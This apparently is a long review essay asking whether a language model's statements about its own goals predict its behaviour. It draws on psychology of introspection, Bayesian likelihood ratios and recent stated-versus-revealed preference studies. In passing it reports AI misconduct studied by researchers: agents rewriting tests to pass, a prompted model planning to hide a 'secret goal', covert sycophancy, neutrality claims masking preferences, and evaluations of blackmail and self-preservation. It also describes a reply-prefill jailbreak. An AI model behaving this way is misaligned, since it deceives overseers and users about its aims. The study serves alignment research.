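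Critics soon also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When the critics reanalyzed one study, they found clear evidence that people did have access to what had influenced them. They thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have this access. In 1984, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that verbal reports are valuable evidence when researchers combine them with other data. This seems the right standard for models' reports too.

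### Choices that people didn't make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for preferring that face. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

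The same thing happens with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), supermarket shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled the chosen one again and explained why they liked it. The experimenters had secretly swapped the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

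Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, summarizing later work, also reports that many people still miss the switch when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

The toddler's parents would be surprised if she accepted apple juice instead of the ball, but not if she accepted it instead of pear juice. Preferences between two faces or two jams are weak and have no consequences, so a statement about them may have little to describe. Johansson and colleagues, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021), did not doubt that people "can form very specific and detailed prior intentions". They doubted only that we can take this for granted in everyday decisions.

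A similar caution applies to models. If an experimenter edits a model's earlier answer and asks the model to justify it, the model may well do so fluently, which would be a weakness that people share.

### From intention to action

Premise (3) depends most on whether people do what they say they will do. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group's. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. The change in behavior suggests that intentions affect what people do, though the treatments may also have changed behavior in some other way. If people simply did what they intended, one might expect the two figures to be closer.

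So people's stated goals are tied to their motives, but loosely. Someone who sincerely plans to run every morning may have forgotten about rain, or may like running less than she thought. The lower rungs can also work against her plan, which she made in words, because years of reward have made her fond of staying in bed. An observer who knew only her reward history might predict her behavior better than she does.

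This is a problem for the idea that the lower rungs make people's statements reliable. The lower rungs give people strong and lasting motives, which make a statement more reliable when it is about one of those motives, as with thirst, but less reliable when it commits someone to act against one.

### Keeping one's word

Many statements about goals are also reliable because other people hold the speaker to them. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house on Saturday. He wakes up tired and would much rather stay in bed, but he goes because the friend is expecting him and will remember if he doesn't. His promise was good evidence of what he would do, even though it did not describe what he felt like doing on the day.

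This tie depends on memory and reputation. The man has to remember the promise, the friend has to know who made it, and the man has to lose something by breaking it. His own memory may be the weakest part. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman in which high school students discussed busing children to schools outside their neighborhoods for racial integration. A persuasive classmate in the discussion was secretly working for the experimenters. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it, and they remembered having opposed it all along, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check these recollections against the original answers. People who forget what they used to think can still be held to it if someone else has kept a record.

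Pezzulo and colleagues would instead emphasize the bodily and emotional systems that support empathy and attachment, which they say allow people to keep reliably to ethical constraints. The two explanations overlap. A reputation is no use to someone who doesn't care what others think of him, and the man in the example has to foresee his friend's disappointment. So accountability in people also uses reward and foresight. But it requires only that the speaker has something to lose and that other people keep track, so it doesn't depend on thirst, pain or any particular bodily need.

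A company has no body and feels nothing, but customers can often rely on its promise to replace a faulty washing machine, because they can complain, sue or shop elsewhere. The people who run the company do have bodies and feelings, so it isn't a pure example of an agent without them. Still, customers can predict whether the company will keep its promise much better from the warranty and the courts than from its managers' emotions.

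Most of this is missing when a language model makes a promise in a chat. By default, the model may have no record of the promise in the next conversation, and a user it lets down can't damage its reputation in any way it would detect. Developers can supply some of what is missing by storing the promise where the model will see it, keeping transcripts, and changing the model's parameters if its actions don't match its words. They can also put thousands of copies of the model in the same situation and count how many keep the promise, which no friend could do with a person. But this works only for situations the developers think to test, whereas friends and colleagues see a person in situations that nobody planned.

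### A weaker version of the premise

Premise (3) claims too much. People's needs and their ability to look ahead tie some of their stated goals to their behavior, most closely when the goal is simple and the need is strong. The tie is looser for long-term plans, which often also depend on other people's expectations. It is weakest for explanations of past choices, where people seem to rely on much the same common theories that a model can learn from text.

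The weaker premise still leaves a difference between people and models, most clearly in how they learn to say "I want". A toddler who asks for juice when she wants the ball doesn't get the ball, so she learns to name what she actually wants. In pretraining, a model's "I want" is corrected only against the word a human author wrote next. In post-training, a rater may prefer "I want to give you accurate information" because it is a good thing for an assistant to say, without knowing whether it is true of this one. Rewarding an agent for passing tests gives it something to pursue, but doesn't necessarily teach it to report that goal. To teach that, the training would have to compare what the model says it is pursuing with what it then does.

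## When is a model's statement of its goals evidence of what it pursues?

A company interviews two people for a job running a warehouse. One loves the work and the other needs the money, and both say they have always been passionate about logistics. The first is telling the truth, but the interviewer learns almost nothing from the claim because both candidates make it.

The argument's conclusion, (4), is that a model's stated goals are unreliable evidence of its operative goals. They may be unreliable because a model would state the same goals whatever it wanted. A model that wants to help its users will probably say so, but its saying so is weak evidence of that goal unless a model that wanted something else, or wanted nothing, would be less likely to say it.

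### How much a statement is worth

The evidential weight of a statement is the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{goal})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{no such goal})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a model with the stated goal makes the statement, divided by the probability that a model without the goal does. An observer multiplies the old odds that the model has the goal by this ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

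Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's operative goal is to help its users (all figures here are invented). The model would output "I want to help" 95% of the time if it had this goal and 90% of the time if it didn't. Seeing this statement raises the observer's probability that the model has the goal to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a model without the goal would output the statement only 30% of the time, the probability rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. The statement is stronger evidence in the second case because a model without the goal would produce it less often.

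In the first case, the observer would learn more if the model did not say "I want to help." A model with the goal fails to say this 5% of the time and a model without it 10% of the time, so the probability that the model has the goal drops to 33%. Similarly, an interviewer learns more from the rare candidate who doesn't claim to be passionate.

Asking the model again adds little evidence. Twenty independent statements, each with the weak ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, would together raise the probability to about 75%. But the same training produced all twenty. If a model without the goal learned from that training to say "I want to help" once, it probably learned to say it every time.

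Unusual statements can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a coding agent whose operative goal is passing tests admits this 20% of the time, while an agent without that goal says it 1% of the time. From the same starting point of 50%, the admission raises the probability that the agent has the goal to 95%, even though agents with the goal usually hide it or fail to recognize it. Conclusion (4) therefore can't be equally true of everything a model says about its goals.

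### Why a model might say it anyway

Training on human text could by itself produce a result like the 90%. When someone in a document asks for help, the reply often begins with an offer to help, so a model that has learned to predict text will write that offer regardless of what it later pursues.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver the products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model had no body, so it could not do what it said it would. It seems to have copied the promise from people, who can usually deliver things when they promise to.

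Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, also got a model to state a more worrying goal. They started Claude Opus 4's written reasoning with a remark about not revealing its "secret goal of" and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, and then planned how to hide this. An AI that sacrifices everything to make paperclips is a common example in writing about AI disasters. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged such a goal, and think the model took it from that writing. A model's confession to a bad goal can therefore be as weak a form of evidence as its promise to help, at least when the experimenter wrote the beginning of the confession.

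Assistant training can further raise the probability that a model states a goal it doesn't pursue, because raters may reward an eager answer whether or not it is true of the model. Developers also have views about what an assistant should say about itself. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* describes an assistant as "supposed to say" that it is an artificial intelligence, and perhaps also that it has no feelings. Once a model has learned a required answer, the answer is mostly evidence of what the developer required.

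The ratio does not have to stay near 1. Training that compared what an agent said about its goals with what it did would make false statements less common and true ones more informative.

### Uninformative, misleading or a lie

Even if a model's statement of its goals is no evidence of what it pursues, the model isn't necessarily deceiving us. The statement may not mislead anyone, and if it does, the model may still not be lying.

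Marks and colleagues discuss a training option that shows the first difference. Developers could teach a model to answer questions about its emotions by saying that the matter is unclear and that it was trained to give this answer. The model would say this whether or not it had emotions, so the answer would be useless as evidence about them. But it would not mislead anyone, because the model would disclose that it was trained to give it.

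A statement can mislead a listener who overrates it as evidence. Someone who assumes that unhelpful models say "I want to help" only 30% of the time will be 76% confident in the statement, when they should be 51% confident. Training could also make a statement more misleading by pushing its ratio below 1. For example, an assistant trained to keep users talking might say "I care about you" 95% of the time, while one that did care might say it 80% of the time and otherwise suggest calling a friend. The statement would then be slight evidence that the assistant doesn't care.

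A lie requires more, since the speaker has to say something it believes is false. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could simulate an Alice who pretends not to know, and she would be lying. Or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them and Alice is never asked, so the system misleads its users although neither character lies.

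Researchers can look for lies by comparing a model's words with its internal states. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models with between 0.6 and 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience. The models consistently attributed consciousness to people and denied being sentient themselves. The researchers then applied classifiers, programs trained to detect what a model believes from its activations, and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This counts against the denials being lies, but they still aren't good evidence that the models aren't sentient, because training might have taught a model both to say this and to represent it as true, whether or not it is true.

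Inheritance from human text supports only the weakest of these charges, that a model's statements about its goals are uninformative. It can explain why a model might have the words for a goal without having the goal. To show that the statements mislead, a critic also needs facts about the listeners or the training. To show that the model lies, the critic needs evidence that it represents its real goal and states a different one, so a model with no access to its real goal can't lie about it in this sense.

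### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch made a closely related argument about feelings in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, also carried by York University's news site (YFile, 2023). The essay starts with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it was afraid of being turned off. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient.

Andrews and Birch compare this with how scientists look for pain in animals. An injured animal may tend its wound or come to prefer a place where it once received a painkiller. It may also give up food it used to value to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough. These markers make pain more probable because pain would explain them. An octopus that shows many of them can't have learned them by reading about what convinces people.

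Language models are trained on text that describes what people count as signs of sentience. Andrews and Birch define gaming as a non-sentient system's use of human-generated training data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people of its sentience. The system need not intend to deceive. They imagine asking a model for an advertisement for a soldering iron and getting a plea to take its misery seriously. They point out that even this would prove little, because their own essay, which includes the plea, would soon be in the training data.

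Andrews and Birch don't apply this reasoning to goals, but it holds for them too. People learn what someone wants partly by asking, and human writing contains many convincing answers. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers raises a similar doubt about models' reports of consciousness, and adds that it is easy to get models to say the opposite. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions experiments in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly lowered them again. If a leading question can get a model to claim the opposite goal, its answer is better evidence of how the question was worded than of what the model pursues.

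Mimicry raises the bottom of the ratio, but how far depends on how well and how consistently the system mimics. In the job interview, for example, a few of the candidates who only want the money will forget to sound passionate. Andrews and Birch's claim that a marker open to gaming "loses its evidential value" is therefore too strong as a general rule, since it would mean a ratio of exactly 1.

Goals can also be checked against behavior in a way that feelings may not be. A system could perhaps behave exactly like a creature in pain and feel nothing. An operative goal is much harder to fake consistently, because it is defined by the outcome that behavior is organized to bring about. If a coding agent repairs the program even when nobody is looking and cheating would be quicker, the claim that it only imitates wanting the program to work has little meaning.

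Actions can still fool an observer who sees too few of them. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient, built at Imperial College London to train doctors, that responds to pressure with the facial expression of someone in pain. Similarly, an agent might repair programs honestly only in situations like those in its training. To detect this, an observer would have to watch it in unfamiliar situations, where the imitation might fail.

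### Beliefs and opinions

Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion helps explain how someone could sincerely say one thing and be organized to do another. In his 1994 lecture, he asked whether polar bears believe that snow is white in the same sense as a man called Tom does. A bear deals with snow all its life but has no sentence about it to agree with. Dennett complained that philosophers had built their theories of belief entirely on "language-infected" cases like Tom's. In a note, he called states like Tom's "opinions" and cited his essay "How to Change Your Mind" (chapter 16 of *Brainstorms*, 1978). He returned to the contrast in *Two Contrasts* (1991).

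An opinion in this sense is a commitment to the truth of a sentence. *If you want my opinion* (2007), a guest post on a philosophy blog, explains that people often form opinions because somebody asks for one. The question forces them to stop deliberating and put a vague thought into words, which Dennett regarded as making up one's mind. Much of what people do needs no such commitment. A man may hold the opinion that flying is safe, and defend it with statistics, while gripping the armrests during takeoff. He isn't lying, because his opinion is different from the state that moves his hands.

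Dennett's distinction concerns beliefs, but a similar one seems possible for goals. A woman asked about her plans may commit herself to the sentence "I want to learn Italian" and never open the textbook. A language model is constantly asked questions and has learned from text how people answer them, so it might commit itself to many such sentences but have few of the states that would make it act on them.

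This distinction supports (4) only as a possibility. It shows that what someone sincerely says can differ from what causes their actions, but not how often this happens in any particular model. Someone who holds an opinion also sticks to it and defends it, at least until she hears a good reason to change it, and a model may not do this. If a model claims one goal and later the opposite because the questions differed, it doesn't even have an opinion about its goals.

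A model's statements may also influence its later behavior more than a person's do, because they are part of the text it continues. Marks and colleagues note that a common way to make a model answer a harmful request is to begin its reply with something like "Sure, I'm happy to help you". The model then tends to continue as if it had agreed. Such a statement predicts what follows well because it helps cause it, even though it didn't come from any prior willingness to help. The effect should fade as the statement disappears from the text the model is working with.

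In 2023, Dennett himself remarked that language models lack higher-order desires and that there is "no reason to trust them". A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish that he didn't want cigarettes. Dennett did not present the remark as a consequence of the Tower, but it fits the example of the man who promised to help a friend move house. The man would rather stay in bed, but he goes partly because he wants to be someone who keeps his promises. Without any such desire, a speaker would have no internal motive to bring what he wants into line with what he has said.

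Dennett's remark is a good reason not to trust a model the way people trust a conscientious friend. A record of past statements that matched past actions could still justify more limited trust, like customers' trust in a company's warranty.

### One character that speaks and acts

The first reply to (4) is that a model's words and actions may come from the same source. Marks and colleagues call their version of this reply the persona selection model. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, since predicting a story or an argument requires some grasp of what the people in it want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits largely explain what the system says and does.

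This reply uses premise (1) against the conclusion. Human writing contains both the goals people state and what they go on to do. A character who says she cares about accuracy is more likely to look things up than one who says nobody reads the footnotes. A model that has learned this will tend to produce the statement and the behavior together. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant's character could cause both its words and its actions, as thirst does in people, but with no body involved.

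Training a model on descriptions of a character can change how it acts when playing that character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Training on actions can also change what a model says. A model trained to write insecure code, with no explanation, can come to express a desire to harm people. This broad malice does not appear if the user asks for insecure code in the training examples. A person who sabotages code is probably hostile, while one who writes bad code on request is only following instructions, and the models seem to generalize accordingly.

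Marks and colleagues also looked at text outside the Assistant's replies. They wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if a coin came up heads and another if tails, and let the model continue the message. In one version, heads meant a probability problem that the model tends to choose when given the option, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it systematically favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model was usually close to even. The preference evidently affects more than the Assistant's answers to questions about its preferences.

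Role play can equally be a reason for distrust. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats it as one, because the same model can play characters who claim to be conscious and characters who deny it. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, goes further and says that a model doesn't play one definite character. Because it picks tokens partly at random, he thinks of it as playing a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new token narrows the set. Rerunning the conversation from an earlier point could produce a different character. The reply therefore works only if post-training has made one character dominant and stable, which is much more plausible for a heavily trained assistant than for a base model.

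Even a stable character might not fully determine a system's behavior. Marks and colleagues consider a system trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to switch to a livelier character when a user is getting bored. Each character could be sincere about its own goals, and none would want to keep the user engaged. The system's behavior as a whole would still be organized to keep the user engaged, and no character would report this. The researchers don't know how completely the Assistant explains the behavior of current systems. They had not noticed it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but think it could in the future.

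The reply also has a weakness. If a model learns from people how words relate to actions, it will learn that people's words only loosely predict what they do. It will also learn from many fictional characters who say one thing and do another.

### A goal as whatever best predicts behavior

Another reply also comes from Dennett, who described the intentional strategy, or stance, in *True Believers* (1981). To predict what something will do, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have those beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay in his memory, quotes his example of Martians who invade the Earth. If they are clever enough to get here, they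 have beliefs and desires in this sense, however strange their insides.

On this view, a model's statements are part of its behavior, so an observer who wants to know what a coding agent is after should look for the goal that makes the best sense of everything it does and says. The question in (4) is therefore the wrong one, because it treats a goal as something hidden behind the behavior, which a statement may or may not reveal. Suppose the agent says it wants the program to work. If it then rewrites the tests, its many edits outweigh that one sentence. If it instead repairs the program and warns the user that one of the tests is wrong, the sentence fits the rest of its behavior and helps an observer predict what it will do next.

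In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) similarly defend the claim that models have goals, but they start from plain observation rather than Dennett's theory. They say that language models often have goals "either explicitly stated or clear from their behavior", and that ChatGPT wants to answer its users' questions. As further examples, they give five things Claude listed when they asked what else it wanted, including understanding its users and correcting its own mistakes.

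That step is open to the objection from gaming. Claude supported each item with a description of its own habits, such as asking clarifying questions, but both the claims and the descriptions came from Claude. An observer can take the intentional stance without accepting the list, but must check whether "Claude wants to correct its mistakes" predicts what Claude does after a mistake better than some rival description does.

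A reader's comment under *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* notes that people can say a thermostat wants the room to be warm without expecting it to make long-term plans. They understand "want" differently for a thermostat and for a person, and they don't yet know how to understand it for a language model. When a model outputs "I want to help", people may assume the loyalty and persistence that the word implies in a human, when the model's behavior supports only a weaker sense of the word.

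Dennett could recommend the intentional stance and also say, without contradiction, that there was no reason to trust the models. A poker player, for example, treats her opponent as a rational agent with goals, and for that reason doesn't believe what he says about his cards.

### Perhaps there is nothing to report

The remaining reply rejects the assumption, shared by the argument and the other two replies, that a model has an operative goal. Shanahan accepts that an agent with tools can meet goals in a narrow sense. If it plays the part of an assistant who sends emails and buys things, "real emails are sent, real items are purchased", and there is little difference between playing the part and doing the job. But he says the agent has no needs or desires of its own, "not even a desire to help the user". When a model says it wants to survive, he sees only role play, because it has no body,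 personal history or memory of its life, and so no self worth preserving. Farrell and Shalizi also object to treating models as self-motivated agents.

If this is right, the calculation with 95% and 30% starts from the wrong prior probability. After hearing "I want to help", someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that the model had any such goal will raise that to about 3%. The statement is as informative as before, but the estimate stays low because the person already thought the model was unlikely to have such a goal.

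Cappelen and Dever answer several objections to attributing goals to models while discussing whether things can go well or badly for a model. One objection is that models have no goals because they have only been trained to act in certain ways. They reply that a state can come from training and still be real, and that the objection depends entirely on the word "only". Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he was only a basketball player. Another objection is that the goals belong to the trainers, since the model didn't choose them. They reply that parents instill many of their children's interests, and those interests still belong to the children. They add that ChatGPT, given a chess position, can choose whether to play to win or to lose, and can then play accordingly.

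These replies show that an imposed goal can be real, but not that any particular model has a lasting goal. In the chess example, a user's request creates the goal, which may be gone when the game ends. A model's statement that "I'll play to lose" might reliably predict its next ten moves even if the model has no lasting preference between winning and losing.

Shanahan thinks a longer lifetime and persistent memory could eventually make it reasonable to speak of a model's needs and desires. He was writing in February 2024 about fairly simple conversational agents, so his denial is weaker evidence about agents that work for days and keep notes.

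### Where the replies disagree

The three replies lead to different predictions about the same coding agent. Suppose developers train it further on documents that describe it as caring above all about keeping programs short. This training includes no code examples and never rewards the agent for shorter programs.

If one character produces both the agent's statements and its actions, the agent should start to say that it likes short programs and also write shorter ones, much as Pangolin answered in German. If only its statements changed, the persona view would be hard to defend, at least for this agent. The intentional stance doesn't predict either result. According to the intentional stance, some set of goals and beliefs will predict what the agent does in new situations better than a list of its past habits would, after the training as before it. That could be true even if interpretability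 researchers found nothing inside the agent resembling a character or a stored goal, which would count much more heavily against the persona view.

If no goal guides the agent's behavior, predictions based on one should fail when its circumstances change. Suppose it normally shortens programs by deleting comments, and the developers then protect the comments from editing. An agent pursuing short programs would find something else to cut. An agent without a goal would keep trying to delete comments, or go back to writing as before. Its statements could still accurately predict its next few steps, but only while it was able to delete comments.

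## How well do models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior?

Many shoppers say they would pay more for free-range eggs, then buy the cheapest box. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference and what their choices imply a revealed preference, and have long known that the two can differ. Researchers now use this distinction to compare what ordinary, already trained language models say about themselves with what they do. This comparison is the most direct way to test conclusion (4).

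A model's stated preferences are harder to compare with its choices than a shopper's are, because the model's survey answer and its choice can both be a few words of text. Researchers therefore disagree about what counts as a revealed preference.

### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions and several concrete versions of each. One general question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one concrete version, the model controlled an autonomous car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into one other person. In another, it would have to swerve into two people.

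They asked each general question in ten different wordings and counted how often the model chose each side. Then they counted how often its concrete choices followed the principle it had favored. The deviation is the difference between the two proportions:

$$D=|P(A\mid\text{context})-P(A)|$$

Here A is the principle the model favored in the general questions. If it chose A in nine of the ten general questions but only half of the concrete ones, D is 0.4. The average D was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 was much more consistent about equality and fairness (0.20) than about reciprocity (0.62). Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for every question, because a model's answers are often influenced by the ones it gave earlier in the same conversation, which makes them more consistent.

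A model's answer in a concrete case can differ from its general answer without being inconsistent. Someone can accept one death to save five people but hesitate to accept one to save two. Other questions hardly concern the model's preferences. In one case, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the concrete version, the model played Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and had to say which of two women he liked. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objected to this role-play and to treating a forced choice between "she" and "he" for a nurse or an engineer as a sign of gender bias.

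Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the more basic objection in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the model's answer about the car is also a stated preference, because the car is imaginary and the model has no reason to think it is real. If they are right, Gu and colleagues showed that a model's general statements can poorly predict its answers about particular cases, but not that its words differ from its actions.

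### Letting a model answer "it depends"

The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues had compiled in 2025 from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Mahajan and colleagues derived each model's stated ranking from its choices between pairs of values in the abstract, and its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, which Chiu and colleagues had developed from questions such as whether to lie to save a sick child. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

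When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between their answers to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely between models. The researchers then let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. The models did so in at least 48% of cases, and some did every time. A ranking based only on the remaining firm answers matched their choices in the dilemmas much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few firm choices were left to rank.

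So the same model's account of its priorities can look accurate or inaccurate depending on the form of the questions. The 0.7 suggests that a priority a model states freely is better evidence than one it states because a researcher made it choose. However, the figure doesn't cover the many comparisons in which the model took no side, and the dilemmas were still hypothetical.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further from theirs. Including the ranking was evidently not enough to make the models act on it, which resembles the knowing-doing gap in the Gemma2 model.

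### Where stated preferences predict well

The best evidence for trusting models' statements comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which they preferred in every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and used the answers to build a ranking for each model. When the models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

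In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. This advice has practical consequences because people ask chatbots where to give money.

Stated preferences also predicted refusals. The models often declined to choose for the user, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models took more attempts when their stated preference for the recipients was weaker (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on the recipients. For their most preferred recipients, they nearly always said that the decision was a personal one. Their claims of neutrality were a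 sign of low preference, since they said they had to stay neutral in 27 to 30% of refusals for their least preferred recipients, compared with 1 to 2% for their most preferred.

The preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. In another test, the user was competing to answer questions about short passages and planned to donate the winnings to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On complex tasks with many steps, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

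Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a similar contrast. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving animals, countries, religions and policies. A single ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the others with 94% accuracy on average. But according to Wang and colleagues, offering the models outcomes they preferred did not reliably improve their performance. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about this kind of test, illustrates why this matters with models that rated the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than those of Western Europeans, which would be alarming if it affected their behavior.

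### Tasks that models had to do

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, and required each model to do the tasks it chose so that its choices had consequences. Readers can compare these choices with the usual descriptions of a helpful assistant. But the researchers did not ask the models to predict their choices, so the experiments do not measure whether models do what they say they would.

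In the first experiment, models chose between shorter and longer versions of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues, even when the amount of output was the same. This difference was larger in more capable models.

In the second, the model chose which of two questions to answer. Most came from Quora, but the researchers based 20 others on what models had written when free to write anything, usually contemplative essays. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. This effect is equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

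In the third, the models chose between professional tasks and had to start working on the one they chose. They tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate.

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. An assistant that does this while saying it wants to give people honest answers is describing itself incompletely. But users rarely let a model choose between two questions, and a model that avoids a question when it has an alternative might still answer it honestly when it doesn't. The researchers also had to correct for position bias, because six of the 20 models strongly favored either the first or the second question regardless of what it was.

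Models' questionnaire answers seem to overstate their generosity in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in standard psychological and economic tests than in strategic games.

### Is the description about the model at all?

A model might predict its behavior correctly without any knowledge of itself. Suppose it predicts that a persistent user could talk it out of a right answer more easily in philosophy than in algebra, and is right. It might have some access to its own tendencies, or it might just be applying general knowledge about AI assistants.

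Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a large study to separate these possibilities. They used nine evaluations, which measured how often a model:

- treats applicants differently because of their age, race or gender
- answers academic questions correctly
- gives up a right answer when the user disagrees
- picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points
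- lies under pressure
- uses a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaks an airline's rules for a demanding customer
- hands that customer over to a human
- resorts to blackmail, leaks secrets or lets someone die in scenarios that threaten its goals or its continued operation

Six of the twelve entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to low.

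Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of how often a model gives up right answers, each condition is an academic subject. Suppose a model gives up 10% of its right answers in algebra, 30% in history and 60% in law (invented figures). If it predicted 5%, 20% and 40%, every prediction would be too low, but the correlation between its predictions and its behavior would be almost 1, because the predictions rise from subject to subject much as the actual rates do. If it predicted 0% for all three, its predictions wouldn't vary, so a correlation couldn't be calculated, and Blandfort and Pawar counted that as zero.

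Even perfect self-knowledge would not produce a correlation of 1, because a rate measured on 20 questions depends partly on chance. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest achievable correlation, which they called the noise ceiling. They left out cases where the measurements were too noisy or the behavior didn't vary.

They also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

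$$\text{self-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56, so a little over half of the measurable variation is specific to that model. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for academic accuracy, where most models do worse on the same subjects, to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A failure to predict rule-breaking is therefore much more informative than a failure to predict academic accuracy.

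The main results are these average correlations with the model's actual behavior:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself and given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and given the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same record | +0.28 |
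| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' average behavior | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behavior, the answers fit the model's own behavior at +0.27 and the other models' at +0.25. If the answers came from introspection, they should have fit the model's own behavior clearly better. Nisbett and Wilson reasoned the same way about students who predicted the effects of a passage they had not read.

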